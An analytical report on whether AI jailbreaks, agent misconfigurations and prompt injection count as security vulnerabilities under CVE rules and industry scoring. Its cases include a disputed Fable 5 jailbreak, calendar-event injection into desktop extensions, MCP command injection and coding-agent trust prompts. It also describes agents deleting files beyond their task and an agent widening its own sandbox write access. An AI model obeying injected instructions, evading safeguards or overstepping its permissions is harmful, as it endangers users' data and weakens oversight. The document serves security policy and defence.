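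Microsoft has changed what it counts as a security boundary several times, adding non-boundaries in 2019 and 2020 and new boundaries in 2024. A supplier that decides this for itself can do so to suit its own interests, but Microsoft dates and publishes the changes, so finders can at least check the current boundaries before they start work.

### Features that attackers use as designed

*The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, a NIST report by LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012), counts feature misuse as a type of vulnerability, alongside software flaws and security configuration issues. A software flaw is an unintended error that benefits nobody, whereas a misuse vulnerability comes with a useful feature. The designer trusted people to behave in a certain way, and an attacker abuses that trust. For example, an email program that displays formatted messages also lets a fraudster disguise a link.

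A feature that works as designed can still have a misuse vulnerability, because the vulnerability comes from the design. But LeMay and colleagues also point out that every feature rests on some assumption about trust, so every product always has misuse vulnerabilities. Knowing that a product has them therefore isn't enough to decide what to fix, so they adapted CVSS to rank them.

LeMay and colleagues' main example is the Address Resolution Protocol, which computers on a local network use to find one another. A computer accepts any reply as true, so an attacker on the same network can send false replies to divert or block traffic. LeMay and colleagues gave this weakness a base score of 4.8 out of 10. The score fell to 3.7 once they allowed for how rarely attackers exploited it and the limited remedies available, and rose to 5.4 for an imagined organisation where the weakness was widespread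 and accurate data mattered a great deal. They gave a base score of 4.3 to another example, malicious files sent through instant messaging, even though the only remedy was to uninstall the software.

A model that explains how malware works fits this category well. Its supplier assumes that most people who ask are students or defenders, and an attacker breaks the assumption. (A jailbreak involves something more, because the attacker also gets past a control that the supplier built to catch people like them.)

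The scoring fits much less well because it counts only direct harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system itself. In the instant messaging example, LeMay and colleagues treated the damage a malicious file does when someone runs it as indirect and left it out. An ordinary jailbreak would get "none" on all three measures, since any harm it does comes later and to someone else.

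### What the CVE rules exempt

Three CVE rules address similar issues. One of them, Rule 4.1.2, excludes behaviour with no security impact, so a finder has to show, for instance, that an attacker has gained something.

Under Rule 4.1.4, physical attacks count only where the supplier has built or claimed a defence against them. Microsoft applies much the same logic to BitLocker.

Rule 4.1.6 is the most important one for jailbreaks. Under this rule, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. An antivirus program isn't vulnerable just because it misses a new virus, for example. A bypass can still count as a vulnerability if the technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. The rule introduces these two exceptions with "for example", so CNAs can presumably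 recognise others.

A classifier is clearly a detection technique. Refusal training is harder to categorise because it is part of how the model behaves, and it neither runs as a separate detector nor makes some other flaw harder to exploit. A CNA that read rule 4.1.6 strictly could apply it to the classifier but not to refusal training, although most CNAs would probably treat the two alike.

Under the neighbouring rule, 4.1.5, flooding a server with traffic doesn't normally reveal a vulnerability, but a supplier's failure to include common defences against flooding may be one. The rule covers only denial of service, but by analogy, the lack of any safeguards on a powerful hosted model might count as a vulnerability even though no single bypass of an ordinary safeguard would. Arguments about particular jailbreaks miss this case.

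### The case against calling a jailbreak a vulnerability

A user who gets a prohibited answer from a hosted model in their own session has not crossed a boundary between users. If the answer is also in a textbook, rule 4.1.2 seems to exclude the report. If it isn't, the supplier can cite rule 4.1.6, because the safeguards are known to be imperfect.

The supplier can now add that perfect safeguards are impossible. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues this by adapting a proof from mathematical logic. It runs roughly as follows:

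1. A supplier's policy blocks certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because anyone can make a prohibited prompt longer without changing what it asks for.
2. A checker is any mechanical procedure that confirms a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it.
3. For a blocked prompt *x* and a number *n*, take the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
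4. Now write a program that searches through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If *n* is a million, that is 20 bits.
5. For a large enough *n*, this program is itself shorter than *n* bits. If it ever finished, it would be a short program that outputs something no short program can output. So it never finishes, and the checker never confirms the statement for any prompt.

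Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. A second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept prompts of limited length. There are still far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

This conclusion does not follow from the last step. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about how long a program must be to produce the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing anything about such programs. For example, the theorem applies even to the checker of a filter that refuses every prompt, yet no prompt can get past that filter.

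Suppliers seem to face a trade-off between missing dangerous behaviour and blocking harmless behaviour. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a result of this kind about guardrails that stand between an agent and the computer on which it runs programs. If "dangerous" describes what programs do, and some programs are dangerous and others aren't, no algorithm can block all the dangerous ones and nothing else. A guardrail could still block every dangerous program if its supplier were willing to block some harmless ones too.

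Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts can get past safeguards is very plausible, whatever one thinks of the proof. But it gives attackers no method for finding those prompts, and it includes no estimate of how many there are or how much effort it takes to find one. In NIST's announcement of the proof, Vassilev recommends that suppliers keep searching for new attacks, keep updating their safeguards and prepare to recover quickly, so that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

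These impossibility results do little to settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no program can reliably check all other programs for a given kind of behaviour, so nobody can guarantee to find every bug in ordinary software either. Nobody concludes from this that bugs are not vulnerabilities. An impossibility result supports the premise of rule 4.1.6, that the safeguard is inherently imperfect, but it cannot show whether a particular bypass comes from that imperfection or from a mistake a competent engineer would have avoided.

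Vassilev doesn't use the proof to excuse jailbreaks. The paper defines an AI system's security as its ability to withstand attacks that make it violate its policy, so a successful jailbreak is a security failure by this definition. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev compares undiscovered jailbreak prompts to zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the defender doesn't yet know about.

### Third parties, claims and universal jailbreaks

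The point about the user's own session is persuasive because most software is supposed to protect its user, but when a jailbreak does harm, the victim is usually somebody else. Vassilev describes the attackers as people who want to misuse the information "downstream to harm others". Looking only for harm to other users of the same product would miss nearly all of that harm.

Microsoft doesn't treat the line between administrator and kernel as a security boundary, because administrators control their devices. Someone using a hosted model has only a session on the supplier's computers, subject to limits that the supplier sets. The comparison with an administrator works much better for a model whose weights anyone can download. People who run such a model can retrain it or remove its classifier, so a jailbreak gives them little they couldn't get in other ways. The exception would be a model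 whose supplier claimed that its safeguards could survive tampering.

But harm to third parties can't be enough on its own. People write blackmail letters in word processors, and nobody reports that as a vulnerability, because no supplier has promised to prevent it. A jailbreak must also violate some claim the supplier has made, much as rule 4.1.4 requires for physical attacks.

But a supplier can advertise a safeguard as something attackers should not be able to bypass, as Microsoft does with BitLocker, or as something that helps, as it does with UAC. AI suppliers mostly make the second kind of claim, which a single bypass does not contradict.

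Universal jailbreaks are the best candidates for the exceptions in rule 4.1.6. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how quickly the balance between attack and defence has shifted. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours had produced no universal jailbreak of its defences. The next month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

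That probably doesn't make GPT-5.5's safeguards "fundamentally ineffective". AISI's testers are among the best in the world, and safeguards that delay them for six hours may stop almost everyone else. But if a universal jailbreak is already public and works for a beginner on the first attempt, the safeguard has more or less stopped working.

The exception for faulty implementations is easier to apply. If a programming error lets some requests skip the classifier, that error is a specific vulnerability that engineers can fix in the ordinary way. But the finder usually can't tell from outside whether this has happened, because they see only a prohibited answer. The supplier has to investigate to know whether rule 4.1.6 excuses the bypass, so it can't sensibly cite the rule as a reason not to read the report.

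### The Fable 5 episode

The disagreement became public in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, to everyone.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. CNAS describes this as the first use of such powers to restrict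 an AI model.

The administration and Anthropic described the same finding differently. The administration attributed it to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic answered, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic had seen a demonstration, and the vulnerabilities in it were minor and already known.

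Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was a borderline case of routine defensive work. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. The Amazon technique had got into this "safety margin" but had not reached anything Anthropic considered dangerous.

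Anthropic also showed the report privately to Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards on vulnerability disclosure. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws or flaws they had planted themselves. Fable 5 refused one request and then did closely related repair work, which, after several manual steps, produced scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders need a model to do this, that it was "not a guardrail bypass", and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing code.

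This is strong expert testimony, but it comes from one reader, whom Anthropic chose. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for the assessment. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop reports that they argued Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at this work compared with others they use every day. According to Moussouris, the signatories hadn't read the report, so the letter is better evidence about models in general than about what Amazon found. Senator Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the controls. On 26 June, CNAS considered the severity of the jailbreak still unresolved.

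The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not say this.

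Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but it acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, so the second prediction was right. Anthropic fixed a behaviour that it didn't consider dangerous and that its outside expert didn't consider a bypass, and customers who write software now have more harmless requests refused.

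The Amazon finding looks weak under the CVE rules. If many other models give the same result without any bypass, an attacker has gained hardly anything, and the report fails rule 4.1.2 before rule 4.1.6 needs to be considered. In ordinary software, a company could not defend a flaw in its server by pointing to the same flaw in another company's, because each flaw puts different customers at risk. But an attacker who can get the same information anywhere has little reason to care where it comes from. However, if every supplier measures its own jailbreaks against what other suppliers' models will do, they could all become more permissive together without anyone ever having a reportable vulnerability.

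### Anthropic's list of intended behaviour

After restoring access, Anthropic published a detailed list of the cyber uses that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block, along with a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The list has four categories, and the last column of this table explains what each implies for someone who reports an answer.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends | What an answer would mean |
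|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block every request | The safeguard has failed |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate | The safeguard has failed, even if the user is an honest professional |
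| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin | Nothing in particular |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow | The product is working, and a refusal would be a false alarm |

The list serves roughly the same purpose for Fable 5 as Microsoft's criteria do for Windows. A finder can look up a behaviour before reporting it and cite the limit the model has breached. Anthropic can't easily claim afterwards that it never meant to block ransomware. The list states what Anthropic intends but doesn't guarantee how the model will behave, and Anthropic expects to change it.

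It would have helped in June, though perhaps not entirely in Anthropic's favour. Most of the Amazon finding belongs under low-risk dual use, because other models could find the same flaws. But the report also included code that demonstrated an exploit, and Anthropic puts writing exploits under high-risk dual use. The allowance for things that other models can already do covers finding vulnerabilities but not writing exploits, and Anthropic blocks automatic exploit generation. On a literal reading, Fable 5 should have refused to produce that one demonstration.

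Moussouris would presumably reply that the code was a test for a fix. A good test of this kind shows that an attack works before the fix and fails after it, so the same script can be both a test and an exploit. Even with a list of categories, someone would have to look at the code to settle that case.

The line between high and low risk also depends on what other companies' models can do. If only Fable 5 could find a flaw in July but several models could find it by December, the same answer would move from blocked to mostly allowed. That is reasonable, but it means a report should state which other models the finder tried and when.

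Anthropic also names some things that it does not try to prevent, including disclosure of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a supplier gives its model. It publishes its own system prompts, doesn't regard their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk and doesn't intend to stop it, although people have often treated extracting them as a successful attack. Extracting them reveals no secret and breaks no policy, so "that is how it works" is a complete answer to such a report. That answer would not be enough from a supplier that had told its customers their instructions would stay confidential.

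### When a prohibited answer is a vulnerability

A jailbreak is a technique, so its closest equivalent in software is an exploit. Resilient Cyber makes the same comparison. The vulnerability, if there is one, is the gap in the safeguard that the technique uses, and many differently worded prompts may get through the same gap.

By default, a user who gets a prohibited answer in their own session has found a flaw, not a vulnerability. Rule 4.1.6 was written for safeguards that everyone expects to fail sometimes. The CVE Program prefers to assign an identifier in doubtful cases, but there isn't much doubt about a narrow bypass that yields commonly available information. The supplier should still accept and record the report, because the answer broke its policy and only the supplier can check whether the cause was a programming error or whether the same gap lets through something worse.

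The default should not hold when a hosted model provides a dangerous capability that its supplier has said it blocks and that the user couldn't easily get elsewhere. The attacker has then gained something, which satisfies rule 4.1.2, despite the supplier's specific claim to block it. The default should also not hold when either exception in rule 4.1.6 applies. A public universal jailbreak that anyone can use would often meet both conditions.

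The CVE Program covers only cybersecurity vulnerabilities, so the more dangerous of two jailbreaks may have the weaker claim to an identifier. A ban on writing malware is easy to accept as a security policy because it protects other people's computers. A ban on instructions for biological weapons is harder to classify that way, because it protects people's lives. A weaker claim to an identifier seems a poor reason for the supplier to treat a jailbreak as less urgent.

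The position changes again when the model can do things that its user can't. Resilient Cyber argues that the same jailbreak poses a completely different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model with access to a company's production systems. Suppose a shop's assistant can open every customer's order history, and only an instruction to refuse stops it from showing them to strangers. A customer who jailbreaks it to read somebody else's orders has crossed a boundary between users, which is a vulnerability under any of the definitions since 1999. The shop should fix this in its own software, by giving the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's orders.

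## Configuration: faults in how a model is set up

The shop whose assistant could open every customer's orders had set it up badly, and the model's supplier couldn't have fixed that. In software security, the supplier is usually responsible for the product as delivered, and whoever changes a setting is responsible for the change. This division works less well for agents, partly because the person who chooses a setting often can't tell what the agent will do with it.

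### Who answers for a default

Under rule 4.1.3 of the CVE Program, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. The Program warns that these decisions may cause more disputes than others. Most of the rule's six parts depend on what the user could have known.

A CNA must first make a reasonable effort to find out what the defaults are, from the documentation, general knowledge and common uses of the product. It should count a default as a vulnerability if the default makes direct exploitation possible or causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour. It may excuse a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. It should not count an authorised user's change to the defaults if the change is well documented or commonly understood. If a supplier decides that one of its defaults is a vulnerability, or changes a default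 to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree.

This wording protects suppliers much better against complaints about a user's changes than against complaints about their own defaults. A CNA may count even a well-known bad default as a vulnerability, but should not count a documented change by the user. Arguments about agents therefore tend to depend on whether the setting was the default and whether the user could have understood it.

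Ordinary software has many examples of insecure defaults. Liferay, a system for building web portals, did not by default make new users verify their email addresses, so a stranger could open an account with somebody else's address. An administrator could have prevented this by changing one setting, but the default still has an identifier, CVE-2023-33949, which appears on CIRCL's *CWE-1188* page. The makers of Filament, a toolkit for web applications, also treated one of their own defaults as a security fault. CIRCL records that Filament initially stored files publicly so that developers could preview uploads without extra work, but its export feature then stored data publicly that should often have been private.

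MITRE's *CWE-1188*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, covers insecure defaults that the supplier expects an installer or administrator to change. MITRE, which added the entry in 2019, explains that developers often choose the most open and convenient default because they assume the administrator can or should change it. CIRCL lists 404 vulnerabilities under the entry.

*The Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2010) proposes a severity score for insecure settings, to complement CVSS and the misuse score. It classes a vulnerability as a configuration fault if the setting involved changes only the product's security, and as feature misuse if the setting also changes what the product can do. Turning off an email program's phishing protection affects only security, whereas turning off formatted email also removes a useful feature, so a vulnerability tied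 to that setting counts as misuse. An agent's approval requirements are hard to classify this way. Turning them off makes the agent less safe, but it also lets the agent work through the night, which may be why the user wanted it.

Scarfone and Mell mostly use "exploiter" instead of "attacker", because authorised users sometimes take advantage of a bad setting without knowing it. An agent that deletes its own user's files fits this description more easily than it fits the CVE definition. They also note that some settings have no safe value. Locking an account after one wrong password stops guessing, but it lets anyone lock a user out by deliberately entering a wrong password. Approvals have a similar problem, since a user who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps may stop reading them.

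They presented the system as an early step. Its data would not be directly useful for making decisions until someone had scored every security setting in the major software products. Nobody could score every setting of a model, because one of its main settings is free text.

### The settings of a model

Products differ, so this table gives the usual position.

| Setting | Who can see it | Who can change it | Usual default |
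|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Supplier and deployer; users only if one of them publishes it | Supplier, then deployer | The supplier's text in a consumer product; little or nothing when a developer uses the model directly |
| Tools and permissions | Whoever installs them; other users may see only the results | User, deployer or administrator | Few tools, but a newly installed one may have all the user's own privileges |
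| Approval mode | User | User, unless an administrator fixes it | On for risky steps |
| Optional filters | Deployer; users see only refusals | Deployer, within the supplier's limits | Varies for hosted models; usually none with downloaded weights |
| Connected data | Whoever connects it | User or deployer, but outsiders may be able to add to it | Nothing connected |
| Changes to open weights | Whoever made them; others only if that person documents them | Anyone with a copy | The version the supplier released |

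The table includes connected data because of indirect prompt injection, although such data would not normally count as configuration in software. Anyone who can send the user an email or an invitation can influence what the agent does, and the user doesn't choose what arrives in a mailbox they have connected.

The rule on changes by an authorised user also assumes that the person who changes a setting bears the risk. In a company, an administrator may turn off approvals for everyone, and an employee who has never seen the setting may lose files as a result. The rule excuses the supplier if the supplier documented the setting well. The administrator's choice also gets no identifier if the assistant was never available outside the company. The employee should still report the problem to the deployer, which is the only organisation that can change the setting.

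Someone who republishes altered weights becomes a supplier. If they removed the safeguards and didn't say so in the description, their users have an undocumented default, and the original supplier isn't responsible for it.

### A calendar event and a desktop extension

In February 2026 the security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Anthropic's assistant use other programs on a computer. An attacker could put instructions in a calendar event, and if the user asked Claude to deal with their events, Claude could follow those instructions and run the attacker's code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, LayerX counted 50 affected extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.

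Anthropic declined to fix it because it "falls outside our current threat model". A spokesperson said the user must have installed the tools intentionally and "granted permission to run them without prompts". In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), the spokesperson added that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices".

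Microsoft, by contrast, names the boundaries it will defend, so people who find flaws can hold it to them. A supplier promises very little if the user's settings define the boundary, because nothing those settings permit can cross it.

Roy Paz of LayerX told CSO Online that rival agents from Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instructions, but that Claude's extensions don't. Anthropic replied that the user had turned the prompts off. If so, the rule on documented changes favours Anthropic, at least for each permission on its own. The combination is harder to excuse, because someone who lets Claude read a calendar and run programs may understand both permissions without realising that together they let anyone who can send an invitation run programs.

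The extensions also run with the user's full privileges and without a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic, not the user, chose this design. Anthropic compares the extensions to other third-party software, which people expect to have such access. But browser extensions, which share the name and also install with one click, run in a sandbox, so some users will be surprised by this access.

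Outside experts disagreed. Roy Ben Alta, who runs an AI company, said that agents are meant to chain actions, and that companies should control which extensions they deploy. Rock Lambros, who runs a security firm, replied that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for its coding agent, Claude Code. Lambros has the better argument on the default, because a safer default was evidently possible. Paz expects that a fix would take weeks of redesign.

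### One protocol, ten products with identifiers

These extensions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that most agents now use to connect to tools. In a common arrangement called stdio, the agent's software starts the tool as a program on the same computer, using a command written in a configuration file. In April 2026 researchers at OX Security showed that many products let untrusted people or content change that command, which allowed attackers to run commands of their choice. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable.

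OX asked Anthropic to restrict the commands in its official toolkits. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's reason: "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX also reports that Anthropic considers the arrangement a secure default and leaves developers to check the input, but VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this account of Anthropic's position comes only from OX.

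Several others gave OX similar answers. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, said application authors must check untrusted input, and Google had no immediate plans to fix its coding agent, Gemini CLI.

OX Security lists ten products built on MCP that received CVE identifiers. LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT were patched, and Upsonic added a warning. The coding tool Windsurf received an identifier for a critical vulnerability because a malicious web page could change its configuration without any action by the user. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot had the same underlying weakness but asked the user for at least one approval. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* explains that their suppliers therefore considered it expected behaviour, not a vulnerability, even if the user didn't know what the configuration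 file contained.

Rule 4.2.14 prescribes roughly this outcome. Developers can use the protocol securely if they don't let strangers write the command, so each product that does let them should have its own identifier. OX complains that one change to Anthropic's toolkits would have protected all of these products. Both positions can be right, because the rule determines which products have a vulnerability, and the easiest place to fix it may be somewhere else.

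ITPro reports that Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio connections, while still placing responsibility on developers. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now excludes reports that show only that one side of a stdio connection can crash or block the other, because a malicious tool can already run code once someone has started it. The policy states that stdio is "not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs tools with reduced privileges must enforce the separation themselves. The documentation is clear and helps developers, but it doesn't reach the person who clicks "allow" in a finished product.

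The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns against treating such risks as isolated problems to patch at the interface, and calls for changes that start with the design of the protocol. The protocol's July 2026 overhaul seems to have gone the other way. According to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*, it moved critical security responsibilities to developers and platform operators. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* excludes the inherent vulnerabilities of AI models from its tool's threat model. The suppliers of the model, the protocol and the tool could each tell a user who reports a failure that someone else is responsible for it.

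### What the user agrees to in a trust prompt

Coding agents work in folders that developers have often downloaded from strangers, so many agents first ask whether the user trusts the folder. In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI reported that Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all start the tools named in a project as soon as the user accepts. All four preselect "yes". Adversa AI's *TrustFall* adds that Claude Code's prompt used to warn about these tools and let users decline them, but that Anthropic removed the warning in version 2.1.

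According to NameOcean's *The Trust Trap*, Anthropic holds that a user who accepts the prompt gives informed consent to everything in the folder. Adversa AI doesn't dispute this threat model, but it does dispute whether the prompt informs anyone. The old warning counts against Anthropic because it shows that a more informative prompt was practical. Adversa stopped treating the matter as something to report to each supplier separately because, as it says of all four tools, "you can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention". Under rule 4.1.3, though, a shared convention is a poor excuse, because a common default can still surprise users.

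The code editor Cursor had the prompt turned off. When someone raised this publicly in November 2023, a maintainer replied that the protection, Workspace Trust, was off by default and that users could turn it on. Researchers at the security company Imperva found the same problem in 2024 and wrote in *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* that they were surprised to learn they weren't the first. Oasis Security raised it again in 2025, in *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)*, and Cursor gave much the same answer and promised updated guidance. A CNA could excuse this default only if it was widely known, which is hard to argue when security researchers keep discovering it.

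Cursor has handled related reports inconsistently. In 2025, a fault that let a downloaded project start an attacker's program when opened became CVE-2025-64109, with a severity of 8.8. In July 2026, Manifold reported a fault of the same class in a newer feature. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor fixed it within three days by putting the command behind the trust prompt, and six days later closed the report as merely informative. Cursor's reasons were that the user has to open a malicious project and that Manifold had not shown a way round Workspace Trust. Manifold replied that opening other people's projects is what the product is for.

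Under the last part of rule 4.1.3, other CNAs should agree when a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability. Cursor changed the behaviour without accepting that there was a vulnerability, so it is arguable whether this part applies. Suppliers should be able to improve a default without the change always counting as an admission of a vulnerability. But it is strange to record a specific report as "informative" when the supplier changes the default within days and the change stops exactly what the finder demonstrated.

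Cursor also changed its response to a report by the security company Mindgard that its editor would run a program planted in a folder when a Windows user opened that folder. Cursor first pointed to Workspace Trust as a control for customers who "include working with potentially malicious repositories in their threat model". In August 2026 it changed the editor so that such a program no longer runs when the folder is opened, according to its *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*.

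### An agent deletes files: four versions

In the third of the five cases, an agent running with approvals switched off deletes its user's files. The deletion is an incident, but Rule 4.1.3 applies to the setting that allowed it. That setting would also let an attacker's hidden instructions delete files, so the inquiry doesn't end just because no attacker was involved this time.

Suppose first that approvals were off by default. The supplier is then responsible for the default, and CNAs should count it as a vulnerability unless it is both well documented and widely known. A sentence deep in the manual isn't enough. The supplier has a much stronger case for the exception if it sells the product as a fully unattended agent and says so on the first screen.

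If the user turned approvals off after a clear warning, the setting is not a vulnerability. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for a family of programming languages, applies a similar test, under which a fault may not qualify if exploiting it requires users to ignore warnings or disable security features. But the user agreed only that the agent could act without asking. If the agent deleted files that had nothing to do with its task, such as tax records when it was asked to rename photographs, that is a flaw in its behaviour, and the supplier should accept and record the report.

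A safety switch with a misleading warning should count as a vulnerability, although the rule doesn't fully cover this case. If the warning mentions "fewer interruptions" but not deletion, the user's change was neither well documented nor commonly understood, so the supplier loses the exemption for users' changes. But the part of the rule about surprising behaviour covers only defaults, and the user changed this setting. The CNA therefore has to use the general definition and decide whether the product broke an implicit policy or a claim. It did, because a user can reasonably expect the description of a safety switch to state what it turns off. The Windows shortcut flaw, in which the display hid part of a command, is a precedent for giving an identifier to a misleading interface.

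The last possibility is that approvals were on and the agent deleted the files anyway. If ordinary code was supposed to enforce the approval and the agent got round it, this is a familiar kind of vulnerability. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50548* describes a close parallel. Before version 3.0, Cursor ran an agent's commands in a sandbox by default, but the agent could change a setting that determined where the sandbox let it write, so a malicious agent could write files outside the project.

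Sometimes, though, the approval step is only a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to ask first. The model will usually follow that instruction, but may not always. If the supplier wrote it and presented it to users as an approval setting, the supplier claimed a safeguard that the product didn't reliably provide. That should count as a vulnerability, which the supplier can fix by enforcing the check in code. If a deployer wrote it and relied on nothing else, the supplier should record a behaviour flaw and the deployer should repair its faulty set-up.

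Settings determine only what an agent can do, even when code enforces every one of them. An agent with permission to delete temporary files may have to decide for itself which files are temporary, so documentation can describe the permission exactly and still give the user little idea of the risk.

A supplier could do better by publishing a measured rate, for instance that an agent with approvals turned off deleted something outside its task in one of every 10,000 test sessions. Users could weigh that warning, but it would go out of date. If a model update raised the rate to one in 100, the warning would be misleading even though nobody had changed a setting.

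## Social engineering: when a person or a model is deceived

Security teams call it social engineering when a criminal imitates a bank in an email and a customer types a password into the wrong site. Bug bounty programmes for ordinary software usually reject reports of it. AI suppliers sometimes reject reports for the same reason, but for an AI product that reason can cover two different situations. An attacker may fool the model, or the model may pass the attacker's lie on to a person who trusts the model.

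### Why software suppliers reject these reports

The mail program that delivered the false email worked correctly, and no change to its code would stop the customer from believing the message. The weakness is in the person, whom the supplier didn't make and can't repair. Suppliers give a similar reason for rejecting reports of attacks that users have to carry out on their own accounts. For example, a scammer may persuade someone to paste code into their browser's developer tools, where it runs with that person's access. The website can't distinguish the code's actions from ones the person intended.

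Suppliers do make an exception for products that make the lie more believable. In its severity classification for Windows, Microsoft defines spoofing to include cases where an attacker can imitate a part of the interface that users must rely on for "valid trust decisions". A trust decision is any action a user takes believing that some information comes from a particular source. Microsoft's examples include an address bar that shows a different address from the site the browser has opened, and a "Do you want to run this program?" box that names the wrong file. Careful users would fall for these too, because the thing they would check is false. Microsoft rates such a flaw as Important, or as Moderate if users are merely accustomed to trusting that part of the interface.

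CVSS covers attacks that need a victim's help, but scores them as less severe. Its user interaction metric is either "none" or "required" in version 3.1. Version 4.0 splits "required" into "passive", for ordinary actions such as viewing a page, and "active", for deliberate steps such as dismissing a warning. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read a system's confidential data, with no other effect, scores 7.5. The score drops to 6.5 if a victim has to click something first.

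Microsoft similarly treats clicking a link in an email as normal behaviour, but typing a web address by hand or clicking through decision boxes as "extensive" interaction, which lowers some ratings. The classification does not depend on how good a warning is or how likely users are to click past it. This is convenient for triage teams, but it favours suppliers whose warnings users tend to ignore.

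### Whose session and whose loss

In a prompt injection, the attacker fools the model. Microsoft published its first severity classification for such attacks in 2023. Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* explains that injected text counted as a vulnerability only if it substantially changed the model's behaviour. A command that made the model perform a completely different task counted, but adding irrelevant information didn't. Microsoft also excluded attacks whose result only the attacker would see.

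Microsoft's current wording requires more, defining prompt injection as a vulnerability in which the unintended output has "a specific security impact". Microsoft rates the flaw Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on their behalf, without any action by that user, and Important if the user has to click something. But Microsoft also lists the ability to "influence or manipulate the generated output" as an impact, so the requirement may be less strict than it sounds.

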